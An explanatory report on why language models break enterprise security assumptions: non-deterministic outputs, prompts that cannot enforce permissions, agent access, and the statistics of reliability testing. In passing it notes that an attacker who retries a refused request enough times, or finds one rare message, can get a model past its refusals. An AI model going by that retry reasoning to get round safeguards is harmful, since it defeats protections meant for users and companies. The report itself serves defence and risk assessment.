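# Security gaps between what enterprises assume about language models and how the models behave

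## How companies build on language models and what they expect of them

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that produces output by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Companies use these models to answer customers, query databases and run routine work on their own computer systems. They seldom build the model themselves. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 deployments. Of these, 17 used closed-source models, and 14 used a model without training it further. The company builds the software around the model, which controls what text goes in and what happens to the output.

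By late 2025, 21% of British businesses had adopted some AI tools, according to official statistics in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Among large businesses, the share was 45%.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer of an online shop types "Where is my refund?" into a chat window. The shop's software builds a longer text around that message. It starts with the system prompt, which the company places before each conversation to tell the model its role and rules (for example, answer questions about orders and never discuss other customers). The software then searches the help pages and order records and pastes what it finds into the same input, a step called retrieval. It may also add descriptions of tools the model can use. The software combines all of this with the customer's question,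 splits the text into tokens, and sends them to the model as one sequence.

The model uses that sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token and appends it to the sequence, and the process repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how random each pick is. The rules in the system prompt are also tokens in the sequence. They affect the output only by making some continuations more likely than others, since no separate step applies them.

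The finished output may be text for the customer to read or a tool call, a structured request such as "look up order 4417" or "refund £30" that the surrounding software recognises and carries out. Only the software accesses the order database directly, using whatever credentials the company has given it. It then adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again.

An agent is a model that runs in such a loop, choosing tool calls and receiving their results until it judges the task done. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes agents as relying on LLMs to reason, plan, decide and act without human intervention. Deployed agents have often had less autonomy than that. Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners working on 86 systems in production or pilot use, and 68% of those who answered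 the question reported at most 10 steps before a person intervened.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "large language model system" to mean the model together with its prompts, retrieval, stored memory, tool interfaces, monitoring and the people who operate it. The wider term is useful because the same sentence from a model can be harmless in one system and disastrous in another.

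### Three deployments

A support assistant chats with customers on a company's website. It retrieves help pages and account records and may have tools for issuing refunds or resetting passwords. Anyone who can open the chat window can add text to its input.

The users of an analytics assistant are usually staff. An employee asks how many subscribers the company lost in March, the model writes a query in SQL (the language of most business databases), and software runs the query and returns a number or a chart. Such an assistant may be unable to change anything.

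An internal automation agent maintains the company's systems. It reads alerts and logs and, depending on its tools, restarts services, edits configurations or deploys new code.

The 20 cases of Pan and colleagues include systems similar to each of these: an assistant for sales staff who handle customer care, a tool for data analysis and visualisation, and an agent that diagnoses outages. The outage agent only writes reports and proposes plans for engineers to carry out. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common such uses are. It describes a January 2026 survey of 228 professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, with funding from the security vendor Aembit. Task automation was the most common use of agents in production, at 67%, followed by data retrieval at 52% and infrastructure work at 41%.

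### What security practice expects of a component

Companies already know how to secure a database or a payment service. Their methods depend on expectations about how such components behave, and language models don't meet five of these expectations.

| Expectation | What rests on it | Model property that conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable results | A test passed today predicts tomorrow's run | Identical inputs and settings can give different outputs |
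| Code separate from data | A stranger's text cannot issue commands | Instructions and data arrive as one sequence of tokens |
| Enforced permissions | A rule in the configuration holds every time | A rule in the prompt only makes compliance likelier |
| Output that means what its format says | Other software can act on a well-formed answer | A well-formed answer can be false, with no error message |
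| Known versions | Behaviour changes only when the company installs an update | Prompts written for one model version may fail on the next |

Ordinary software does not always match the left-hand column either. In SQL injection, a decades-old problem, text typed into a form runs as a database command because the software fails to keep code and data apart. Developers can prevent this by passing the data to the database separately from the command. Language models have no equivalent channel, so prompt injection (text in the input that makes a model follow someone other than the company or user it serves) is harder to prevent.

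*Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, an entry in a risk catalogue from the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), describes how language models can give inconsistent answers. In one example, a support assistant gives one customer a definite answer to a billing query and gives another a vague or conflicting one. The entry also warns that automated test pipelines rely on consistency between runs, so they can miss an intermittent fault, or the fault may not recur when an engineer investigates.

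Long system prompts are one sign of the confusion over permissions. About half of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey had prompts under 500 tokens, but 12% had prompts above 10,000. Prompts tend to get long as teams add guardrails, exceptions and policy constraints over time. Some of those additions are guidance on tone or procedure, which can reasonably go in a prompt. A spending limit or a ban on disclosing records is different because it has to hold in every case.

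People and software both mistake good formatting for competence. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and often come with an admission of ignorance. Language models make errors on easy and hard questions alike, and their wrong answers sound as confident as their right ones. A review procedure that concentrates on difficult cases will therefore miss some errors. Models have improved a great deal since Schneier and Sanders wrote in January 2025, but their argument concerns the pattern of errors more than the rate.

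Pan and colleagues found that prompts, tests and surrounding software become fitted to the behaviour of one model. A newer, more capable model can then break a workflow that the old one handled, and for that reason at least one team kept legacy models running alongside their replacements.

### When an error is a security failure

Security has three standard objectives. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it, integrity means that records and results stay correct, and availability means that the service keeps running. Any of them can fail without an attacker. A support assistant that shows one customer another's address has breached confidentiality, whether a thief tricked it into doing so or the software fetched the wrong record. An analytics assistant that reports a wrong revenue figure has compromised integrity, and an automation agent that deletes a live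 database while cleaning up has compromised availability.

Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that can be "exploited or accidentally triggered", and DSIT counts accidental breaches as well as deliberate ones. Including accidents makes most sense where people or other software rely on the model's output for something the company would protect anyway, such as a customer record or a payment. Without that limit, any badly worded chatbot reply would count as a security problem.

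### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task requires. An analytics assistant that answers questions about sales needs to read the sales tables, but it does not need access to the salary tables or permission to write to anything. This old principle is useful here because it works even if nobody knows why a model misbehaves. If the assistant's credentials do not give it access to the salary tables, it cannot expose them, whether it is following a hostile instruction or making a mistake.

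It is hard to limit an agent to the access it needs. An engineer can work out what access a conventional program needs by reading its code, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Nobody can list those steps in full beforehand, so it is easier to grant broad access. In the survey for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 43% of respondents reported that agents used shared service accounts, 31% that agents ran under a human user's identity, and more than half that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or for other systems. Giving an agent a person's access carries a hidden risk, since the company may have granted that access expecting the holder to use judgement. An employee with permission to delete a customer's account will usually hesitate before deleting 4,000 of them, but an agent might not.

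Copying a user's permissions exactly can also leave gaps. One team in Pan and colleagues' interviews did this and found that its agent could still bypass the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

### How common the assumptions are

Most of the evidence that companies hold these assumptions is indirect and comes from system designs and incidents. For example, a company that lets an agent write to a live database without first checking the output is acting as if that output were dependable, even if its engineers might say otherwise in an interview.

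The security researcher Johann Rehberger drew this inference in a December 2025 essay, which the software developer Simon Willison excerpts in Willison (2025), *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* examined how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Seals in the booster rockets had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each of those flights had still ended safely, and engineers and managers came to accept more damage in small steps, each of which looked reasonable compared with the one before.

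Rehberger sees the same drift in companies that let model output trigger consequential actions. Because nothing bad usually happens, vendors and their customers relax, and some drop human oversight altogether. Eventually, he writes, "organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." These companies may be in a worse position than NASA, which could examine the damaged seals, while a firm whose assistant has leaked a record or returned a wrong total may have nothing to examine. The essay describes how this drift happens but does not measure how many organisations it affects.

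Some staff at large banks know that a model can give different outputs for the same input, so ignorance alone would be a poor explanation for the gap in banking. FINOS, a nonprofit industry group, counts Citi, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase among its members, according to Banking Dive. Technologists at Citi, Morgan Stanley and the London Stock Exchange helped write its framework, according to American Banker's *Banker-led group shares advice on gen AI's hallucinations, other risks*. In November 2025, the group added a separate catalogue of risks from agents (FINOS, 2025). In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from five countries also tell organisations to anticipate what could go wrong with agents and to consider lower-risk ways of handling repetitive tasks. It is unclear whether what some bank staff know about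 models reaches the people who set an agent's permissions.

Surveys from 2026 give some indication of what companies expect, though the most pointed figures come from firms with a commercial interest in the results. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, with comment from the vendor Illumio. Seventy percent of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and 62% had deployed agents before the safeguards were ready. While 84% claimed visibility into their agents, only 49% could audit every action. When respondents ranked their main controls, explicit permissions came last and guardrails inside the AI came near the top. This ranking closely reflects the third assumption in the table, that a model will enforce its own limits. It also suits Illumio, which sells products that restrict what systems can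 reach.

Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a press release from another vendor, reports that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% provisioned agents with least privilege. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, by contrast, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary. Wording may explain part of the difference, since people tend to judge their own systems more favorably than systems in general.

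Evidence from outside the security trade is thinner and less direct. DSIT asked businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI whether they had security practices for its risks. Of these, 24% did, 38% planned to within a year and 31% had no plans. The group includes firms that had deployed nothing yet, so the figures overstate the neglect, and the question did not cover beliefs about models. One DSIT interview addressed those beliefs more directly. A small utilities or production business said of the restricted chatbot on its site, "It's like talking to our website." This expresses the assumption without qualification, although it may be nearly true of a sufficiently restricted chatbot.

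The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consultancy Accenture, reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. It does not specify what those assessments look for.

Two academic studies of software developers suggest that asking people whether they trust AI may reveal little about how carefully they use it. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most of the 14 participants said they did not fully trust AI for security-sensitive code. Yet when they worked with it, none mentioned security in their first prompts, and only 2 caught security problems that the task had not pointed out. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), an analysis of editors that predict a programmer's next change, includes a survey with 269 usable responses, in which developers often accepted suggestions because they looked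 plausible, not because anyone had checked them for security. Both studies concern programmers using coding tools, which is quite different from a bank configuring a support assistant, but the gap between how cautious people say they are and how they act matters for deployments too.

The best evidence that builders do not treat models as ordinary software again comes from Pan and colleagues, who found teams restricting their agents on purpose. In 16 of the 20 cases, agents follow workflows that people laid out beforehand. Six teams give agents read-only access, and three confine them to sandboxes, isolated copies where mistakes cannot reach live systems. The sample leans towards successful teams within the researchers' own professional networks, and the data end in November 2025, which may be why these teams look much more cautious than those in the vendors' 2026 surveys.

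Even these teams told the interviewers that they prioritized quality and correctness over security and relied on the restrictions to provide security implicitly. That is reasonable for integrity and availability, since an agent that can only read cannot delete a database. But the restrictions protect confidentiality much less. Of the deployed systems whose builders answered the question (fewer than 30), 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

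## Why the same input can give different answers

A language model can give different outputs for identical inputs and settings, which is called non-determinism. This has two main causes. First, the software usually picks each token partly at random, by design. Second, rounding in the arithmetic on the servers that run the model can change the output, even after a company has switched off the deliberate randomness.

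### How the software picks a token

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The scores can be positive or negative, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. A token with a higher score always gets a higher probability, and the temperature controls how much higher.

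*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through the formula for a refund agent with four possible next steps. It treats each step as a single token, although a real model would need several tokens to write one.

| Next step | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
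| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software then draws a token from these probabilities, a step called sampling. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch of the line contains the number. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.5 leads to an order lookup, a draw of 0.7 leads to an escalation, and about one customer in fifty gets a denial. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

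The random numbers come from an algorithm that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. Sampling is therefore repeatable in principle, as long as the seed and everything else in the calculation stay the same.

As the temperature falls towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the token with the highest score. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually skips the random draw and takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Without the draw, identical inputs should give identical outputs. Cohere's documentation page *Temperature* states that a temperature of zero "will always yield the same output", but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at zero as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible.

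### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store the numbers in these calculations to a limited number of digits and round off the rest. If a computer kept only three digits, for example, it would store the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 as 1,250. Rounding happens after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

When a computer adds 0.1 to 1e20 (a 1 followed by twenty zeros), the 0.1 disappears, so subtracting 1e20 afterward leaves 0. If the large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, the result is 0.1. This example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025 (inference means running a trained model). The article also reports that adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

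A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will give exactly the same outputs, because the calculations a language model normally uses to produce text combine their parts in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), and every result matched to the last bit. The test checked what had been a popular explanation for varying outputs, that GPUs do many additions at once and the results come back in an unpredictable order.

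To save time, a server processes requests from different customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The low-level programs that do the addition divide up the work according to that size. With a large batch, each processor core can add one request's sum from start to finish. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so several cores each add part of a sum and then combine the parts. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, which changes the rounding.

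A calculation is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Most serving software lacks this property, so the number of other customers' messages in the batch can change the last digits of the result. The contents of those messages don't leak into the answer.

Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a slight change in rounding can put "butter" ahead, and greedy decoding will then pick it. The model then computes the next token from text that includes "butter", so everything that follows may change too.

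Measurements support this account. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran test questions 50 times alongside other prompts and recorded the token probabilities instead of the text. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range of probabilities, but the probabilities themselves varied much more between about 0.1 and 0.9 than near 0 or 1. This difference comes from softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities. A token far ahead of its rivals keeps nearly all the probability after a small change in score. The pattern was similar across four models and four types of processor.

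*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top-scoring token at each step when the same passages were run alone and in batches of 32. The token differed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. Running the passages alone a second time changed none of the top tokens. Every change between the single and batched runs occurred where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of the steps.

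A low rate of flips per token can still affect many answers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a small model solve school maths problems using a less precise number format, and counted 197 flips in about 30,000 tokens, or roughly one in 150. The solutions averaged 119 tokens, and 53.8% of them differed somewhere between the two ways of running the model.

### How much the text varies

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless, but the answers diverged further after it.

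Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the programs that do the addition with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix is slower because it gives up shortcuts that suit particular batch sizes. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The company had not put much work into optimising the fix, so later versions may be faster.

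Storing numbers at higher precision can also reduce the variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no flips when they used 32 bits instead of 16, which they estimate takes about twice the memory and computing. They also trained a model to widen the gap between its top two scores. This cut the share of differing maths solutions from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%, and near-ties remained. Only whoever runs the model can apply any of these remedies, so a company that uses a closed-source model has to rely on its provider.

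Banks have a particular interest in repeatable outputs. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models at temperature zero on three financial tasks, with 16 runs for each combination. Outputs counted as consistent only if they matched exactly. In most of the model names below, the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

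| Model | Questions about company filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The sample is small. A rate of 12.5% is 2 runs in 16, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%. For the perfect scores, the interval starts at 80.6%, so up to one output in five might still differ in longer use. Even so, the gap between the smallest models and the largest one is too wide to be due to chance.

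Khatchadourian and Franco attribute the gap to model size and recommend models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Both work at IBM, which makes Granite. Their explanation looks doubtful. Fu and colleagues compared four sizes of one model family, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and found similar variation in all of them. The stronger evidence is that Thinking Machines Lab made a 235-billion-parameter model fully repeatable by changing only the software that ran it. The finance study tested only one or two models at each size, so it can't separate the effect of size from other differences, such as how the cloud service ran each model or how long its outputs were. A bank that moved to a small model for repeatability might also lose accuracy, which the study did not measure.

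Consistency also depends on the task. At a temperature of 0.2, four of the five models still wrote identical database queries every time, while their consistency on questions about filings fell to between 25% and 87.5%. A query can probably be worded in fewer ways than a written explanation.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated everyday prompts 20 or 30 times each at temperature zero. For OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, the number of distinct answers averaged 24% of the number of runs, or about seven answers in 30 runs. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it averaged 9%. A perfectly consistent model would score 3% to 5%, because its single answer still counts as one. The Llama result is puzzling because that model ran locally on one request at a time, so the batch size never changed, and by the account above its answers should have been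 identical. Nicholson does not explain the variation.

Joshi and colleagues note that final answers, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, are often much more stable than the wording around them. But some of the variation does change whether an answer is right. Earlier research cited by Khatchadourian and Franco found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs at temperature zero.

Testers can also easily miss the problem. On one model and processor, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no variation for passages of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, more than half of the steps varied slightly in batches of 8 or 16, but none did in batches of 32. An engineer who tested only the 512-token passages would conclude that the system was deterministic.

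### Which models still accept a temperature setting

Several leading commercial models no longer let a company choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which covers models released in November 2026, tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give a similar warning for Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume work released in October. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a wider range of values.

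OpenAI made a comparable change with its GPT-5 generation. According to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the model supports only the default temperature of 1. Some later GPT-5 versions accept a temperature setting only with reasoning switched off. Google Cloud still offers the setting and recommends starting at 1.0.

Claude Sonnet 5 accepts requests that set a temperature but ignores the setting without warning, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Agno's *honor temperature 0 on claude for deterministic output* describes a bug with the same effect in Agno's own framework for building agents. The framework's code mistook a temperature of zero for a blank, so Claude ran at its default of nearly 1. A company using the framework could have had "temperature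 0" in its configuration, shown that to an auditor, and been sampling at random the whole time.

Security checks can depend on this setting too. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit can use a model to inspect messages before they reach or leave an assistant. Pouyanpi (2025), in *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models*, reports that the toolkit set a temperature of 0.001 for these inspections and that OpenAI's reasoning models rejected it. The fix stopped sending the setting to those models, so the inspections run at the default of 1, and a borderline message that fails one inspection might pass the next.

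### Incidents, audits and identical cases

If an AI support agent pays a refund it should have refused, it may correctly refuse when an engineer reruns the case. This can happen even with the same conversation, settings and model version, because the engineer cannot recreate the batch of requests that the server processed with the original. A correct second run is therefore weak evidence that a fix worked. The agent's environment also changes between runs, and reusing the random seed does not restore a database row that someone has since edited.

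Hydari and Iqbal advise companies to log an agent's whole path, including the input as the software assembled it, each tool call and its result, and any retries. An investigator can then read what happened instead of having to reproduce it. Ordinary variation can still hide a real defect. Khatchadourian and Franco mention an error that Anthropic reported in September 2025 in the software that picks tokens, which caused random anomalies only at certain batch sizes. A customer would have found it hard to tell these anomalies apart from normal randomness.

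Audits raise a similar difficulty. Financial institutions must be able to reproduce AI-driven decisions months or years later, according to Khatchadourian and Franco. A full log meets much of this requirement because it records what the model received and returned, but it does not let an auditor confirm the record by rerunning the case. It also helps little with hypothetical questions, such as whether a loan applicant's postcode affected the outcome. The auditor would change the postcode and rerun the case, but a different answer might come from the postcode or from the rounding, and it takes many runs to separate the two.

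The third consequence is that identical cases can end differently. Hydari and Iqbal describe a data agent that might write a query for customers whose status is "active" on one run and "active or pending" on another. Two managers who ask the same question would then get different totals, and neither would have a reason to doubt theirs. In customer support, someone who is refused a refund may get it by opening a new chat, so persistent customers can do better than others with the same case. Attackers can also benefit from retrying. If a model refuses a harmful request 99 times in 100 and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

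Fu and colleagues point to a smaller risk, that an attacker might use patterns in the variation to infer a provider's hardware, batch sizes or load. Auditors can use related methods to detect a provider that has quietly substituted a cheaper model.

### The debate over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab treats non-determinism as a defect that engineers can and should fix. Joshi and colleagues disagree, arguing that a language model defines a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and that forcing it to give one answer hides the rest. If a model would produce a dangerous reply one time in twenty, a single greedy run will probably not show it. They report that models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts failed substantially more often when the researchers reworded or reordered those prompts. They add that determinism helps attackers, because an exploit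 that works once will work every time.

The evidence against testing a model once at temperature zero and trusting the result is strong, but the evidence against making the arithmetic repeatable is weaker. Batch-invariant software can sample at random from a recorded seed instead of using greedy decoding, so a company could run a prompt with 1,000 different seeds, see the rare failures, and replay any of them exactly. Repeatable outputs may help attackers develop exploits, but they also help defenders, who can confirm that a fix blocks an attack only if they can reproduce the attack.

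Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability a company might want. Bitwise determinism means identical output every time. Distributional reproducibility means the outputs vary but their frequencies stay the same. Semantic stability means the wording may change but the meaning or decision does not. A refund desk mostly needs semantic stability. An engineer tracing a fault is better off with bitwise determinism and may accept slower responses on a test system to get it.

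Greedy decoding can make text repetitive, and Google Cloud suggests raising the temperature to at least 0.1 if a model gets stuck generating text without end. It also doesn't make answers more accurate. If an assistant gets the refund policy wrong in response to a certain message, it will get it wrong for everyone who sends that message. Such an error is easier to find than an intermittent one, but it may affect more people before anyone finds it.

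Repeatable inference guarantees the same answer only for identical inputs, and customers rarely type identical messages. When Nicholson slightly reworded prompts at temperature zero, the share of distinct answers rose from 24% to 57% for gpt-4o-mini and from 9% to 27% for the Llama model. Some of those answers will have meant the same thing in different words, which the study did not measure. Still, a fully deterministic assistant could treat "Where is my refund?" and "Where's my refund?" differently every time. If a company needs every customer with the same facts to get the same outcome, it has to apply the rule in ordinary code outside the model.

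## What a passed test says about later behaviour

If an ordinary program calculates the right refund for a test order, it will calculate the same refund next week unless someone changes the code or the data, so one test of that order is enough. A language model that succeeds at a task once may fail on the next attempt, and its provider may change the service between the test and the live request. A company therefore has to estimate how often the model succeeds and repeat the measurement from time to time.

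### Counting repeated successes

The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer-service requests. If a tester runs a task n times and sees c successes, the estimate is:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k runs from all n, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k runs that all succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten. For k = 1, the estimate is 0.9. For k = 5, there are 252 groups of five runs, of which 126 contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.5.

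Raising the measured rate of 0.9 to the fifth power gives 0.59. This shortcut overestimates on average, because a lucky sample raises the result more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

Benchmarks average pass^k over tasks, where pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. This distinguishes between agents with the same overall success rate. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth has a pass^10 of 90%, while an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at every task has a pass^10 of 35%. The first agent is much easier to deploy because the company can avoid assigning it the tenth task.

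A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where something can check each attempt and throw away the bad ones, such as code with a good set of tests, but not a refund agent, because its first attempt has already moved the money.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured how much these numbers can differ. They ran each model 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and IT support. Software reset the databases before every attempt and checked the records afterwards.

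| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher average success rate than GPT-6 Astra, so a company that looked only at averages would prefer Sol. But the number of tasks Astra completed on every attempt was more than twice Sol's. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but it completed few of them dependably. The simulated customers were cooperative and kept to one goal, so real customers may be harder to serve.

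Some of these inconsistent results come from slips near the end of a task. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) tested three versions of GPT-5.6 twice under identical conditions on 87 command-line tasks. Each version passed 16 to 19 tasks in only one of the two attempts. In one failure, the agent built a working server, confirmed that it answered, and then ended its session, which shut the server down. Agarwal and Jain, who work for the vendor Failproof AI, added instructions that appeared at moments like this. For the strongest version, the share of tasks passed twice rose by 9.2 points, while the share passed at least once changed by only 1.2.

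### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a support assistant handles 300 test messages without leaking a record. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test runs 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1%. An assistant that leaks a record in one conversation out of 100 would still pass that test about one time in 20.

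| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures a month at 50,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 4,750 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But to bring the limit down to one failure a month at this volume, a company would need 150,000 clean trials, which is three months of traffic. Whether 500 failures a month are tolerable depends on the kind of failure. A shop could probably accept 500 clumsy answers, but not 500 disclosed addresses. If engineers find a failure and fix it, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

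The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble live requests. Asking ten questions 30 times each gives 300 trials, but these may provide little evidence about an eleventh question. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs of one task from differences between tasks for this reason. In the extreme case, where the model always passes or always fails a given question, the 300 trials provide no more evidence than ten, and the model could still fail up to 26% of new questions.

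The assumption does not hold at all for attackers, because they choose their inputs to cause a failure. Perhaps only one message in a million would make the assistant disclose a record, but that message would work every time. Tests that sample ordinary customers' messages will probably never include it, while an attacker who finds the wording can use it every day. Testers can look for such messages by attacking the system themselves, but if they find none, that result applies only to the methods they tried.

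### Whether more capable models are more reliable

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reliability has risen along with accuracy. The Princeton team released a first version in February 2026. The published version uses twelve measures in four groups and covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

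| Dimension | What the team measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, took similar steps and used similar resources |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy held up when tools failed, data formats changed or someone reworded the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its actual success |
| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the violation was |

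Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available. The tasks were 165 general assistant jobs from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline requests from τ-bench. The team dropped another 24 airline requests because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline requests and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their overall success rate more accurately. Their results on a given task still varied from run to run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On the airline requests, most agents' confidence was no better than chance at separating their successes from their failures, so a company could not have relied on those agents to flag doubtful cases for staff.

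The consistency result needs careful reading because a task gets the top score of 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. It scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, and in general the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. A model that never solves a hard task scores 1, and a successor that solves it in four runs out of five scores 0.36, although any company would prefer the successor. Consistency scores can therefore stay flat even as the number of tasks that agents complete every time grows. The team deliberately kept the measures separate from accuracy, and the results do show that better average performance has not removed the variation.

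Other evidence suggests that a stronger model can be much steadier. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested two models on finding the root cause of system faults, running each three times. The weaker model, Luna, got 32% to 36% of cases right in some runs but wrong in others. For the stronger model, Sol, that share was 7% or 8%, while the share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher than Luna's. However, three runs miss many occasional failures. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will pass three runs in a row 86% of the time, but 20 in a row only 36% of the time.

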